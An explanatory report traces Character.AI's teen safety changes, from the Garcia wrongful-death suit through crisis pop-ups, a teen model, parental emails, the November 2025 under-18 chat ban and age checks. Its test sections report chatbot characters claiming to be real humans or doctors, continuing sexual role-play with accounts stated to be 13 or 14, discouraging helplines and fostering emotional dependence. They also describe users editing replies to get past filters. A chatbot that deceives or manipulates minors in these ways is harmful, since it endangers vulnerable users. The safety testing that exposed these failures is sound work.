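# Character.AI's safety changes for teenagers, from the Garcia lawsuit to the under-18 chat ban

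## Character.AI, the Garcia lawsuit and the sequence of changes

Character.AI is an app and website where people talk with chatbots that play figures from novels and television, celebrities, teachers, therapists, or people the user has made up. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded its parent company, Character Technologies, in November 2021 and opened the service to the public in September 2022. For years it admitted users from the age of 13. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Orlando, Florida, sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Over the next thirteen months the company introduced protections for teenagers, and in November 2025 it barred everyone under 18 from the service's central feature, chatting with characters. The service was still running when the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, as it announced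 in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026).

### How a character works

Shazeer and De Freitas had worked on conversational programs at Google, where De Freitas led the team behind LaMDA, an early language model built for dialogue. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever it receives. Google declined to release that work to the public, for reasons of safety and fairness according to Garcia's *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024), and the two engineers left to build their own product. They returned to Google in August 2024 in a $2.7 billion deal that also gave Google a licence to Character.AI's model. This is why Google is a defendant alongside Character Technologies.

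A character on Character.AI is a chatbot persona, usually written by a user, that runs on the company's language model. To create one, the user fills in a short form with a name, a tagline, a description of up to 500 characters, a greeting and, for more control, an optional "definition", which is most often sample dialogue. The user then chooses whether everyone can chat with the character, only people with the link, or only themselves.

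Character.AI adds the form's contents as context to the same model that drives all the other characters, and that model writes the replies, so no new program is created. Garcia points out in her complaint that the greeting is the only line in a conversation that the character's author writes, and authors cannot read other people's conversations with their characters.

Garcia's side tested how closely the model follows the form. In June 2024, a tester registered as a 13-year-old created a character instructed never to kiss anyone or be sexual. After a few exchanges, the replies described her kissing the tester. A second character, instructed never to curse, listed curse words on request. In a new chat it was more reluctant but still supplied some. The tests lasted about two hours in all, and Garcia's lawyers picked the examples to make a point, but the behavior has an ordinary explanation.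 A language model's replies depend on everything it absorbed in training as well as the author's instructions, and they vary from one conversation to the next. Even careful wording therefore can't guarantee how a character will behave, and dependable protections have to be built into the shared model or around it.

The usual tool outside the model itself is a classifier, a program that sorts text or accounts into categories such as "mentions self-harm" or "probably under 18". Developers decide separately what happens after the sorting. Character.AI was already screening its characters' replies before the lawsuit. In an August 2024 test described in the complaint, another tester registered as 13 saw eight notices that a reply had broken the company's guidelines, but the sexual role-play continued.

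### Why role-play is different

The dispute centres on open-ended chat, meaning free back-and-forth conversation with a character. Unlike a request for a recipe or help with an algebra problem, a role-play has no natural end, and the user comes back to the same companion the next day and continues the story. Character.AI's design strengthened the impression of talking to a person. Typing dots appeared while a reply was on its way, and characters hesitated with an "uhm". Character.AI later added voices and, from June 2024, two-way calls. According to Garcia, many characters insisted they were human when asked.

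In written testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) said Character.AI had deliberately built in long conversations, memory of what a child has disclosed and constant validation of the child's feelings to hook children. She inferred that intent, but the effect she describes doesn't depend on it. Developers generally train language models to be agreeable, and an agreeable model continuing a story tends to go along with the story's mood.

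Fiction also hides what a user means. The *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida reproduces the last messages between Sewell and the character he talked to most. He promised to come home to her, and the character's replies urged him to do it soon. The exchange never mentions death, so a stranger could read it as a love scene, and a keyword filter could miss its meaning.

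### The minimum age

Character.AI set a minimum age of 13 and relied on the date of birth that users gave when they signed up. Garcia alleges that an implausibly large number of users claimed to have turned 13 on the day they opened an account. The app's rating in the app stores was 12 and over until about July 2024, when it rose to 17 and over, some months before any lawsuit. Character.AI's own minimum stayed at 13, and in August 2024 the service still gave an account to a tester who claimed to be that age.

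### What Garcia alleged

Garcia filed her complaint on 22 October 2024 in the federal court for the Middle District of Florida. She sued Character Technologies and its two founders, as well as Google and its parent company, Alphabet. The account that follows is hers and has not been tested at trial.

Sewell began using Character.AI on 14 April 2023, two weeks after his fourteenth birthday. By early summer he was spending much more time alone in his bedroom, and he left his school's junior basketball team. He talked mostly with characters modelled on *Game of Thrones*, especially one named Daenerys Targaryen, and many of the conversations were romantic or sexual, even though he had mentioned his age in them. He also used at least two characters that presented themselves as sources of mental-health support. Late in 2023 he started paying the $9.99 monthly subscription with his snack money.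 When his parents took his phone away, he looked for other devices so he could keep using Character.AI.

His parents sent him to a therapist, who saw him five times in November and December 2023 and diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. The therapist did not know about Character.AI and advised less time on social media. Garcia treats the therapist's talk of addiction as support for her case, which it is to some extent, but the therapist did not assess her central claim that Character.AI in particular brought on his decline.

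On 23 February 2024, Sewell's parents confiscated his phone after trouble at school. He found it on 28 February, exchanged the messages about coming home, and died by suicide that day. The date of his death comes from the complaint. One passage in the court's later order gives the year as 2025, which must be an error because Garcia had already sued by then.

She alleges that when Sewell wrote about suicide, the service neither offered him help nor alerted his parents, and that on at least one occasion the Daenerys character kept returning to the subject. She also alleges that the company had no barriers to keep minors out, such as a check that users were adults or a compulsory fee. (Her lawyers add in a footnote that they do not consider such barriers adequate, but that other companies had at least tried them.) According to her, parents had no controls and no warning about what kind of product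 this was. She further alleges that users had no easy and effective way to report harm and no default settings designed to protect young people, and that minors could not block explicit material.

The complaint also proposes alternative designs, which vary in how much they would have required of the company. Character.AI could have added conspicuous warnings, parental controls and a reporting tool to the existing product. Other proposals would have changed the characters themselves, so that they didn't refer to themselves as "I", tell personal anecdotes, speak in a human-sounding voice or pause as if to think. Together, those changes would have left little of what makes them characters. The defective-design claim lists the simplest alternative first, which is restricting the product to adults.

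The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing chiefly that the First Amendment protects what characters write and that product-liability law does not apply because the app is a service. On 21 May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims proceed. It was not prepared to hold at that stage that the model's output is speech, and it treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. The court had to take Garcia's allegations as true when ruling on the motion, so it made no finding about how Sewell died. Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia and other families in early 2026, before a jury could consider that question.

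### The Texas suit and the company's measures

On 9 December 2024, seven weeks after Garcia sued, two families filed a second lawsuit in the Eastern District of Texas over a 17-year-old boy, identified as J.F., and an 11-year-old, B.R. They allege, as RetailWire reported, that the service caused J.F. to become depressed and harm himself, and turned him away from his family and church. One exchange in the filing implied that it would be acceptable for a child to kill his parents, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). The suit added hostility towards parents to the harms in dispute. It also involved a child below the service's own minimum age, for whom no teenage version of the product would have been intended.

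By 12 December the company had announced a second round of protections. It told Axios that it had developed its new model for teenagers over the preceding month, so the work had very probably begun before the Texas families sued, though their lawsuit may well have hurried the announcement.

Character.AI announced its first changes immediately after Garcia's complaint. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* reported that on 23 October 2024 the company posted its condolences on X and linked to a list of new safety features. It added a tool for parents in the spring of 2025, and ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' policy documents, has a copy of the company's description. When the company closed chat to under-18s that autumn, it was responding to regulators as well as families, and The Record noted the regulators' questions about what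 teenagers encounter in AI chats. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, lists what under-18s could still use afterwards.

| Date | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Crisis pop-up: a notice pointing to a suicide-prevention line when the system detects certain language | TechRadar |
| December 2024 | Teen model: a separate, more restricted version of the language model for users registered as under 18 | Axios |
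| March 2025 | Parental Insights: a weekly email to a parent with time spent and most-used characters | ConductAtlas |
| 29 October 2025 | Announcement that open-ended chat will end for under-18s, together with new age checks | The Record |
| 25 November 2025 | Open-ended chat closes to under-18s; videos, stories and streams with characters stay available | eSafety |

Each of these measures can be judged on whether it worked as the company described and whether it addressed the harm that the families alleged. A safeguard can work as described and still fail to address the harm. Before Garcia sued, for example, small print in the chat window already reminded users that everything characters say is made up. The reminder appeared as intended, but in August 2024 the service recommended a character named Mental Health Helper to a tester registered as 13, and when the tester asked whether it was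 a real doctor, the character replied that it was a real person and not a bot.

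## Safeguards for teenagers who could still chat, 2024–2025

For a little over a year after Garcia sued, Character.AI let teenagers keep using open-ended chat and tried to make it safer. The company screened teenagers' messages and the characters' replies, interrupted long sessions with a notice, and offered parents a weekly email.

### October's promises and December's changes

On 23 October 2024, Character.AI listed only two protections that were already running, according to extracts from its post in VentureBeat's *Character AI clamps down following teen user suicide, but users are revolting* (2024). These were the crisis pop-up, which appeared when a user typed "certain phrases" about suicide or self-harm, and the removal of characters that broke the rules. The other measures on the list were still planned, although TechRadar reported that all of them had already been rolled out. The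 company announced most of the planned measures as products on 12 December.

| Measure | 23 October 2024 | 12 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis pop-up | Live | Live |
| Removal of rule-breaking characters | Live | Live |
| Tighter limits on the model's replies to minors | Promised | Separate teen model |
| Better checks on what users type | Promised | Announced |
| Notice after an hour | Promised | Announced, with less control for under-18s |
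| Reworded disclaimer | Promised | Announced, with an extra warning on "doctors" and "therapists" |
| Limit on editing a character's replies | – | Announced |
| Tool for parents | – | Promised for early 2025 |

Many users hated the October changes. Some lost months of conversations when their characters disappeared, VentureBeat reported, and others complained that the remaining characters had become bland. A few suggested a stricter product for minors so that the main one could stay as it was. The teen model had roughly that effect, since the company could now restrict teenagers' chats without changing what adults saw.

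### The path of a message

Take a message from a 15-year-old who gave her real date of birth when she signed up. Character.AI described the parts of its system separately, but they fit together roughly like this:

1. The system checks what she has typed. If it detects language about suicide or self-harm, the crisis pop-up appears. If the message breaks the rules, the system can block it, and the company said in December that it would end such conversations, according to CBS News' *AI company says its chatbots will change interactions with teen users*.
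2. The message goes to the teen model, together with the conversation so far and the character's description. The company adjusted this model to steer away from sensitive or suggestive replies, and romantic ones in particular.
3. Classifiers check the reply. The company's community guidelines, which ConductAtlas has archived, describe these as additional to the adult ones and more conservative.
4. If the reply passes, she sees it. If it fails, she sees a notice that it broke the guidelines, and the conversation can go on.

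Teenagers also have fewer characters to choose from than adults. The classifiers are meant to catch any unsuitable replies the adjusted model still produces.

Character.AI restricted teenagers' ability to edit a character's replies because some users were doing so to get around the ban on suggestive content, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. The model continues from the whole conversation so far, so a rewritten line affects everything that follows.

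### The crisis pop-up in practice

About a week after the October announcement, before the teen model existed, Harrison Dupré tested the pop-up for *After Teen’s Suicide, Character.AI Is Still Hosting Dozens of Suicide-Themed Chatbots*, an article on the technology site Futurism. The reporter looked for characters built around suicide, many of which advertised expertise in preventing it. One had logged 1.5 million conversations. In a first round of 16 conversations with characters that promised help with mental distress, the pop-up appeared three times, and many direct statements of suicidal intent did not trigger it. Harrison Dupré could ignore the pop-up and keep chatting. When asked for a helpline, one character asked why the user needed other humans.

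The pop-up appeared three times in 16 conversations, but this doesn't show how it performed across the whole service. Harrison Dupré chose characters that were likely to produce bad conversations and tried many wordings to find the limits. Still, the pop-up often failed to respond to plain statements of intent, which should be the easiest messages to catch. The company's reference to "certain phrases" suggests that the system may have matched messages against a list, in which case it would have missed any wording not on the list.

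Character.AI did not answer Futurism's questions, but more phrases began to trigger the pop-up after it received them, so the company had probably extended the list. The suicide-themed profiles were still up when the article came out, and weeks later Futurism found that the pop-up still rarely appeared.

Character.AI handled signs of self-harm better by April 2025, according to *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) by Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates media and technology for families. Obvious signs generally led to hotline information or another suitable response, but testers could still draw out harmful replies with subtler prompts. That weakness is important because Sewell's last exchange with the Daenerys character never mentioned death. The two tests used different prompts and characters, so they don't measure the improvement exactly.

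### The teen filters in practice

Common Sense Media did its assessment with Nina Vasan and Darja Djordjevic of Stanford's Brainstorm Lab for Mental Health Innovation. Testers used accounts modelled on teenagers and on adults and tried to elicit harmful replies, including sexual misconduct, violence, manipulation and encouragement of self-harm. The service refused many prompts from the teenage accounts, but testers still got harmful replies, and some found that the teen protections seemed to disappear entirely in voice conversations. In one such conversation, a character went along with sexual role-play after the tester had made clear that the user was 14. The service kept written transcripts of voice conversations, so the company had text it could have screened.

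The assessment gives examples but doesn't count failures, and some of the examples don't bear on the teen model. An alarming conversation about mixing drugs, for instance, came from an account modelled on a 21-year-old. Common Sense Media based its overall rating, "Unacceptable" risk, only partly on the filters. It also objects to the emotional bond between a teenager and a character, so better filters would probably not have changed its mind. Its *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) recommended that nobody under 18 use any product of this kind.

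The assessment includes no reply from Character.AI. That September, a company spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that people use the characters for entertainment and fan fiction, and that every chat has a prominent disclaimer. This general defence may well describe most use of the service, but it doesn't explain why a protection that worked in text failed in speech.

The parents' advocacy group ParentsTogether Action published a more detailed test the same month in *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025). It ran the test with Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online. Adult researchers opened accounts for five fictional children aged 12 to 15. Four accounts gave the child's actual age, but the 12-year-old's gave hers as 13, the lowest the service accepts. For each child, the researchers picked ten characters with at least 5,000 previous interactions each. They talked to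 each character for 15 minutes and stated the child's age within the first five. They then dropped 24 characters whose replies were perfunctory or repetitive and had longer conversations with the other 26. Both the researchers and the characters brought up sensitive topics.

In about 50 hours they logged 669 harmful interactions. Of these, 296 involved grooming or sexual exploitation, 173 emotional manipulation, 98 violence or other physical harm, 58 risks to mental health, and 44 racism or hate speech. That is about one harmful interaction every four and a half minutes, which ParentsTogether Action rounds to one every five.

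An "interaction" means a single reply, so one bad scene could add a dozen to the total. The average is also weighted towards the livelier characters, because the 50 opening conversations took only 12.5 hours. About three-quarters of the time went to the 26 characters the researchers had kept for being inventive and asking questions.

The filters blocked several replies in which a character was starting a sexual scene, but they removed only the reply, and the relationship that had led up to it continued. A 34-year-old teacher character took a 12-year-old pupil to his private office, swore her to secrecy and admitted to romantic feelings for her, and the filters intervened only when he attempted a sexual encounter. In another conversation, a therapist character asked the tester how old she was, and the system blocked her answer, which was 13.

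The testers were adults, but their accounts had children's birth dates and their messages gave children's ages, so every protection for minors should have applied. A single sexual reply to such an account shows that the protections failed on that occasion. The test can't show how often real teenagers get such replies, because that depends on which characters they choose, what they write and how long they stay, all of which the researchers decided. They included a character called Enticed Stepsister and played along with flirtation. A teenager who uses the app for homework may never see anything similar, while one who has confided in the same character for months could see worse. Measuring how often it happens would take a random sample of real teenagers' conversations, which the company held.

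Jerry Ruoti, Character.AI's head of trust and safety, made part of this argument to The Washington Post. In remarks that Futurism quoted, he said such testing "does not mirror typical user behavior", but accepted that the company had a responsibility to keep making the service safer. His point is a fair objection to the rate but a much weaker excuse for the failures, because thirteen-year-olds do flirt, test limits and ask about things they shouldn't, and the company had built the teen model for these users.

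### Time notices and disclaimers

Character.AI added the one-hour notice to remind users how long they had been chatting and the new disclaimers to remind them that they were chatting with software, but neither feature blocked anything.

After an hour-long session, a notice suggested taking a break. CBS News reported that adults could customise the notice, while under-18s had less control over it. Teenagers could still dismiss it, but the company told Axios that it would "eventually" remove that option.

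Character.AI expanded its disclaimer from a small note into a longer explanation. For characters that users had described as doctors or therapists, it also added a warning that they were not licensed professionals and could not replace real advice. Characters still contradicted the disclaimer. In ParentsTogether Action's test, a dermatologist character told a 13-year-old that it was a real human being. Another character, modelled on the American football player Patrick Mahomes, replied that a boy's mother must be losing her mind when told that she thought it was AI.

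Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan who advised the researchers, considers this a red flag for product safety and says the product is programmed to mislead. "Programmed" may go too far, since a model that has learned to imitate human conversation will readily claim to be human without being told to. But developers can train a model not to make such claims, and Character.AI already had a separate model for teenagers that it could train this way.

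### Parental Insights

When Character.AI announced the teen model, parents had no clear way to find out whether their children used the service. Axios reported that the parents in both lawsuits said they had not known. The company launched Parental Insights on 25 March 2025 to give parents some information about their children's use.

The weekly email listed the teenager's average daily time on the service, the characters they talked to most, and the time they spent with each, according to Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025). It did not include the conversations, and none of the listed items would show a parent that the crisis pop-up had appeared.

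The teenager had to switch the tool on by entering a parent's email address in the account's preferences. The parent didn't need an account. A teenager who wanted to stop the emails needed the parent's confirmation, according to *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (Waters, 2025). Futurism tested this with a decoy account, and the parent did receive a message when the "teenager" turned the tool off. But the emails covered only that account, and nothing stopped a teenager from using another one. ParentsTogether Action's researchers later noticed that the sign-up process didn't offer the tool, so teenagers had to find it themselves.

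Harrison Dupré concluded in *Character.AI's New Parental Controls Are Comically Easy for Kids to Bypass* that the controls depended far too much on the teenager's cooperation. A teenager who is hiding a relationship with a character has a strong reason not to enter a parent's email address.

The company called the tool "an initial step". It promised teenagers that their chats would stay private, and its chief product officer, Erin Teague, said the feature would encourage parents to talk openly with their children about the app. There is a good case for this privacy, and Harrison Dupré doesn't argue for sending parents transcripts, because exposing a teenager's confidences could be embarrassing or even dangerous. But parents can learn little from a character's name. A cartoon animal on the list might be helping with homework or taking part in a sexual role-play.

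Character.AI promised to keep teenagers' chats private from their parents, but the company could still use them itself. A parent who agreed to receive the emails accepted Character.AI's terms and acknowledged a privacy policy that let it collect minors' chats and train its models on them. Harrison Dupré asked whether these parents were consenting to this use of their children's conversations and got no answer.

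A later version connected parents through a tool run by k-ID, and its help page describes daily screen-time totals that update as the teenager uses the app. Parents could not set a time limit and still could not read messages.

### Dependence, false ages and long conversations

Julia Freeland Fisher, who studies technology in education at the Clayton Christensen Institute, told Axios she saw some value in showing parents how much time their children spent with characters. She was more worried about ordinary emotional reliance, which parents can overlook when the stories they hear are about suicide.

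Filters are badly suited to this problem because affectionate messages don't break any rules. In ParentsTogether Action's test, a character modelled on Gwen Stacy from the Spider-Man stories befriended a lonely 14-year-old. She told him she would always be there and that he didn't need validation from anyone else. When he suggested sneaking his phone into school so they could talk more, she called it a great idea and helped him plan it. Most of her messages would look kind on their own. Their effect builds up over a conversation, and a classifier that looks for sexual or violent content has little to flag.

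Common Sense Media points to a four-week study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which people who spent more time each day with ChatGPT were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Lonely people may chat more, so the study doesn't show that chatting caused these problems, but it gives some reason to worry about a product people use for company. Dominic Perella, then interim chief executive, told Axios that models for entertainment should be "fun to talk to", but that quality is hard to separate from the risk for a lonely teenager.

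Every protection for teenagers also depended on the birth date they entered at sign-up. The company told CBS News that it had tools to stop people who failed the age check from trying again. But a child who claimed to be an adult on the first try got the adult model, without the teen filters. Common Sense Media called the reliance on self-reported ages "woefully inadequate" in April 2025. ParentsTogether Action found no age verification that August, two months before the company announced its age-estimation model.

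Conversations could go on indefinitely, and ParentsTogether Action's researchers never reached a limit. Harrison Dupré reported that company executives had put average use at about two hours a day. The service suggested a break after an hour, but when the researchers took breaks, many characters sent messages urging them to come back. Although the researchers were adults who knew what they were testing, all of them reported some compulsion to chat longer than they had intended.

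## The end of open-ended chat for under-18s

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by 25 November. Starting on the day of the announcement, it limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day, and it said it would lower the limit over the following weeks. According to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*, a reprint of a TechCrunch report, the limit would eventually reach zero. TIME reported that users of all ages averaged 70 to 80 minutes a day, so at first the limit would mainly have affected heavier users.

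Character.AI began closing open-ended chat to under-18s on 24 November in the United States, then in other countries, according to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*. The ban covered accounts that the company identified as minors' from the birth date given at sign-up or through its new age checks.

### What under-18s kept

Teenagers could still open the service, read their old chats and make videos, stories and streams with characters. The Verge's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats* reported that they could also still create characters, while *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* reported that they could not. Vodafone's later guide for parents, *Character.ai*, supports The Verge's account, since it lists character design as a general feature and open-ended chat as a feature for adults.

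The main replacement was Stories, a guided fiction format that the company launched as it closed chat. According to Engadget's *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots*, the user picks two or three characters and a genre, then writes a premise or lets the system generate one. The system then presents an illustrated story that stops at intervals for the user to decide what happens next. When TechRadar's reviewer tried a ready-made story about a vampire princess working in a café, each stop offered three choices.

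| | Open-ended chat | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| What the user can type | Anything, in every message | A premise at the start, if the user wants to write one |
| What the user does next | Replies to the character | Picks one of the choices on offer |
| What the system returns | A character's reply, addressed to the user | The next illustrated scene, followed by new choices |
| How it ends | Whenever the user stops | At an ending, which the user can share or replay |

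After the premise, a teenager cannot confide in a character or steer a scene in their own words. The story can't gradually turn into a private relationship, as the chats in ParentsTogether Action's test did. YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* (2025) reports that the company also said Stories would not reuse sensitive content from old chats.

The reviewer called Stories safe but "a bit restrictive", and suggested the company would need something between three fixed choices and free chat to win over teenagers. Trying one ready-made story is weak evidence of safety, though, because a model still generates the scenes and can produce bad ones. ParentsTogether complains in *Character AI just became the first major AI chatbot platform* that some stories use cartoon characters to act out disturbing or inappropriate scenarios, and state officials later objected to Stories too.

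In 2026 the under-18 service was still built around these features. Vodafone's guide, which was online in August, describes Stories with set choices, "livestreams" in which a character talks about a topic, and AvatarFX, a tool for making videos of characters singing or speaking. Users could also follow creators and remix highlights from other people's stories. Adults could text, call or video-chat with characters and join group chats. The company's May 2026 terms, archived by ConductAtlas, gave teenagers a narrower set of characters that excluded those related to sensitive or mature topics. By then the safety settings included options to mute chosen words and hide particular characters from the feed.

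### The company's reason

In a statement quoted by the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2025), Character.AI said that news reports and regulators had raised questions about what teenagers encountered in chats and about how open-ended chat in general might affect them, "even when content controls work perfectly".

Until then the company had relied on filtering individual replies. It now accepted that the conversations themselves might be the problem, as Common Sense Media had argued in April. Matt Navarra, a social media commentator, said in the BBC's *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots* that the company was in effect admitting that "filtered chats aren't enough" when the emotional pull is strong.

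Karandeep Anand, the company's new chief executive, was more guarded and defended the ban as a precaution. Asked about the effects of long chats, he told Metz of Bloomberg, "We don't know whether they're good or bad." He told TIME that new findings suggested the long-term impact could be unhealthy or was not fully understood, and pointed to research by OpenAI and Anthropic on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users. Mashable reported that he also mentioned OpenAI's acknowledgement that long conversations can become unpredictable. He later told The Wall Street Journal that the company had seen teenagers using characters for hours at a time or moving towards restricted topics, according to Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* (2025).

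Anand also expected typed chat to return for teenagers eventually, once the technology allowed "more on-guard experiences". This is hard to reconcile with the company's stated reason for the ban. Better controls would solve the problem if it lay in what characters said, but the company's announcement said that chat might cause harm even with perfect controls. Anand may have been thinking of controls on the length or intimacy of conversations, which the old filters barely limited.

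Anand told The Verge that fewer than 10% of users gave an age under 18, which would be fewer than two million of the service's roughly 20 million monthly users. The true number could have been much higher, since anyone could enter a false birth date, and Anand said the company would not know the "real numbers" until its new age system was running. In *Character.AI Users in Full Meltdown After Minors Banned From Chats*, Harrison Dupré notes that the company had consistently declined to give journalists data on its users' ages.

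Although under-18s officially made up a small share of users, the ban carried a commercial risk. Anand acknowledged that users spent much less time on the other features than on chat, and called the decision "very, very bold". He told TIME he accepted that some users might leave.

### Why the ban came in October 2025

Anand told TIME that the timing had nothing to do with the lawsuits, and stressed that Garcia sued before he became chief executive. That is a weak argument, because the company was still defending her case when he made the decision. But the lawsuits alone don't explain the timing. For a year after Garcia sued, the company responded by adding filters and notices. Legal pressure grew in May 2025, when most of her claims survived the motion to dismiss, but the ban came five months later.

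The regulators' questions fit the timing better. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into seven companies with chatbots, including Character.AI. It asked how they measured, tested and monitored harm to children, according to an interview by Toppo for the education news site The 74. Those questions cover more than whether a filter catches a sexual reply, and they resemble the concern in the company's announcement. Garcia also testified to the Senate that month, and in October California passed a law on companion chatbots.

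On 28 October, the day before the announcement, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to bar companies from offering AI companions to minors. The bill probably did not prompt the ban, because Anand discussed the ban with Metz that same day and the company had already built a new age-estimation model to support it. But the company may have known that legislation was coming. Anand later welcomed Hawley's bill, which would have imposed on competitors a restriction that Character.AI had already accepted.

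He told Metz that the company would eventually have made the change anyway. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the change came that autumn. Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall University, told Toppo that technology companies tend to make such moves when they face legal threats, and listed lawsuits, the federal inquiry, bad publicity and nervous investors as pressures. Most plausibly, the lawsuits made it expensive to keep offering teenage chat, and the regulators' questions made it hard to argue that filters alone were enough. The research Anand cited may also have mattered, but there is no way to tell how much without the company's internal records.

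### Reactions to the ban

Garcia welcomed the change but called it bittersweet in the BBC's *'A predator in your home'*. "Sewell's gone," she said of her son, adding that she would never be able to hold him or talk to him again. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025), she also called the company's age-verification solution "meaningless" unless the company explained how it would work.

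Matthew Bergman, one of Garcia's lawyers and the founder of the Social Media Victims Law Center, said he had not seen a company take responsibility in this manner in 30 years of litigation. Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project, who also represented Garcia, called the ban a good first step but said the original release should have had an age limit. She also objected that the ban left the product's design unchanged for adults, some of whom were susceptible to the same manipulation. This is a serious problem for the company's reasoning, because if long conversations carry unknown risks even with good filters, those risks don't end when a user turns 18. There are, however, ordinary grounds for letting adults take risks that children may not.

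ParentsTogether, whose sister organisation had run the 50-hour test, called the announcement "an important recognition of the serious risks" to children, but said it was unclear about enforcement. Other campaigners wanted the change written into law. Fairplay, a US children's advocacy group, said that companies such as Instagram had usually failed to keep promises they made under pressure. Kathleen Farley of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, saw the ban as a good example of self-regulation and compared it to age ratings for films and video games.

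Teenagers were divided. On the service's Reddit forum, many were angry at the company, at parents or at other teenagers, whom some blamed for misusing the characters. Others were relieved. One commenter who claimed to be a minor compared the app to a drug and said they had tried to quit and failed. Another said that they had spent 13 hours a day on it, that it had stunted their social skills, and that they still felt they needed it. Nobody could verify these users' ages, and people who post on a fan forum are probably more attached to the service than most users.

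### Losing a character

Supporters of the ban also worried about its speed. Jodi Halpern, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned in KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* that some teenagers might feel as though a best friend or boyfriend had died. She said that at least some suicidal behaviour had been associated with such abrupt loss, and asked parents to watch for changes in the weeks after the cut-off. Sewell's last days made the warning more serious, since his mother later interpreted his state after losing his phone as a mixture of withdrawal and grief.

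The company gave teenagers 27 days' notice and time to download their chat histories. Its spokesperson, Cassie Lawrence, told KQED that it had consulted experts in online safety and offered users lists of mental-health resources and other forums for teenagers. It also worked with ConnectSafely, a non-profit that talked to teenagers about how to announce the ban without condescension. It partnered with the outside organisations Koko and ThroughLine to help at-risk users find support. In its message to teenagers, the company said it was "deeply sorry" and acknowledged that most of them used chat within the rules.

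Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media thought Character.AI's handling of the transition fell well short. He considered the time limits better than stopping overnight but wanted a more gradual reduction, active help reaching clinicians, and guidance for parents on recognising dependence. Many parents didn't know their children used chatbots, so they could easily have missed a warning inside the app.

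Halpern asked the California Department of Public Health to warn families. On 24 November, the day before the deadline, it published a notice listing free counselling services and the 988 crisis line. The department's *State Highlights Mental Health Resources for California Youth* (2025) said that experts were still assessing how the change might affect mental health. Newser's summary of the press coverage describes plenty of distress, including a teenager who had cried for days. These accounts don't show how often the loss led to lasting harm, and there appear to be no published figures on that.

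### Other apps and other approaches

A ban also takes a benefit away from teenagers who were using the service without trouble. One told The Wall Street Journal that they turned to the app for comfort when they couldn't talk to friends or a therapist. Critics would see this as the dependence they feared, but it was also a benefit to a teenager who had nobody else to talk to at the time. Anand told TIME that his six-year-old daughter, who used the service through his account under supervision, spoke more openly to a character than to him.

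A ban on one service could leave teenagers worse off if they move to a companion app with weaker protections. Navarra raised this possibility, and Anand said it had already happened after earlier restrictions in 2025, when the number of under-18 users fell because they "went into other platforms, which are not as safe". He gave no data, and the number of declared minors would also have fallen if new teenage users had claimed to be adults. The argument is plausible, but no study or company figures seem to have established where teenagers went after November 2025.

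OpenAI, by contrast, kept open-ended chat for teenagers. In August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, which applies stronger protections and parental controls to users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom its system estimates to be under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). OpenAI presents the product as a learning tool, so even good results wouldn't show that Character.AI could have made long romantic or emotional role-play safe for teenagers.

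### The AI Safety Lab

Alongside the ban, Character.AI promised to establish and fund an AI Safety Lab, which it described as an independent non-profit working on safety for AI entertainment, Gizmodo reported. Anand told The Verge that company employees would staff the lab at first, but that he wanted it to become an industry partnership. He promised details of outside members and founding partners within weeks or months. No partners, budget or research appear to have become public since, and the bankruptcy filing of October 2026 put Character.AI's funding of the lab in doubt.

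## Age checks, enforcement and the states' objections

The ban on open-ended chat could only work if Character.AI knew which users were under 18. Declared birth dates couldn't establish that, so the company introduced the ban together with a new system of age assurance, a term for any method of establishing a user's age. State officials later questioned how well this system worked and whether a new owner would keep the ban.

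### How the age checks work

Most users never have to prove their age. The checks run in this order:

1. The user enters a birth date at sign-up. Character.AI treats anyone who gives an age under 18 as a minor.
2. A classifier that the company built itself, its age model, looks for minors among the remaining accounts, both new and existing. The Verge reported that it infers age from the types of characters a user chooses, combined with other data from the service and from outside companies.
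3. If the model classifies the user as an adult, nothing changes. If it classifies the user as probably under 18, the account loses open-ended chat.
4. An adult whom the model has wrongly flagged can take a selfie to verify their age through Persona, an outside company that checks identities.
5. If the selfie check fails, Persona asks for an identity document, according to the technology site PiunikaWeb (2025).

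The other data includes login information and activity on the service. PiunikaWeb reported that Persona deletes identity documents after a week, and Character.AI says it never sees them.

This order spares most adults from handing over a document, but it requires the company to analyse everyone's behaviour. Behaviour is also an uncertain guide to age. The model may classify an adult who enjoys school stories and cartoon characters as a teenager, or a 16-year-old who likes crime fiction as an adult. EFF, a US digital-rights group, says the main problem with face scans is inaccuracy, particularly for marginalised users, so the selfie check will make it harder for some adults than others to regain access.

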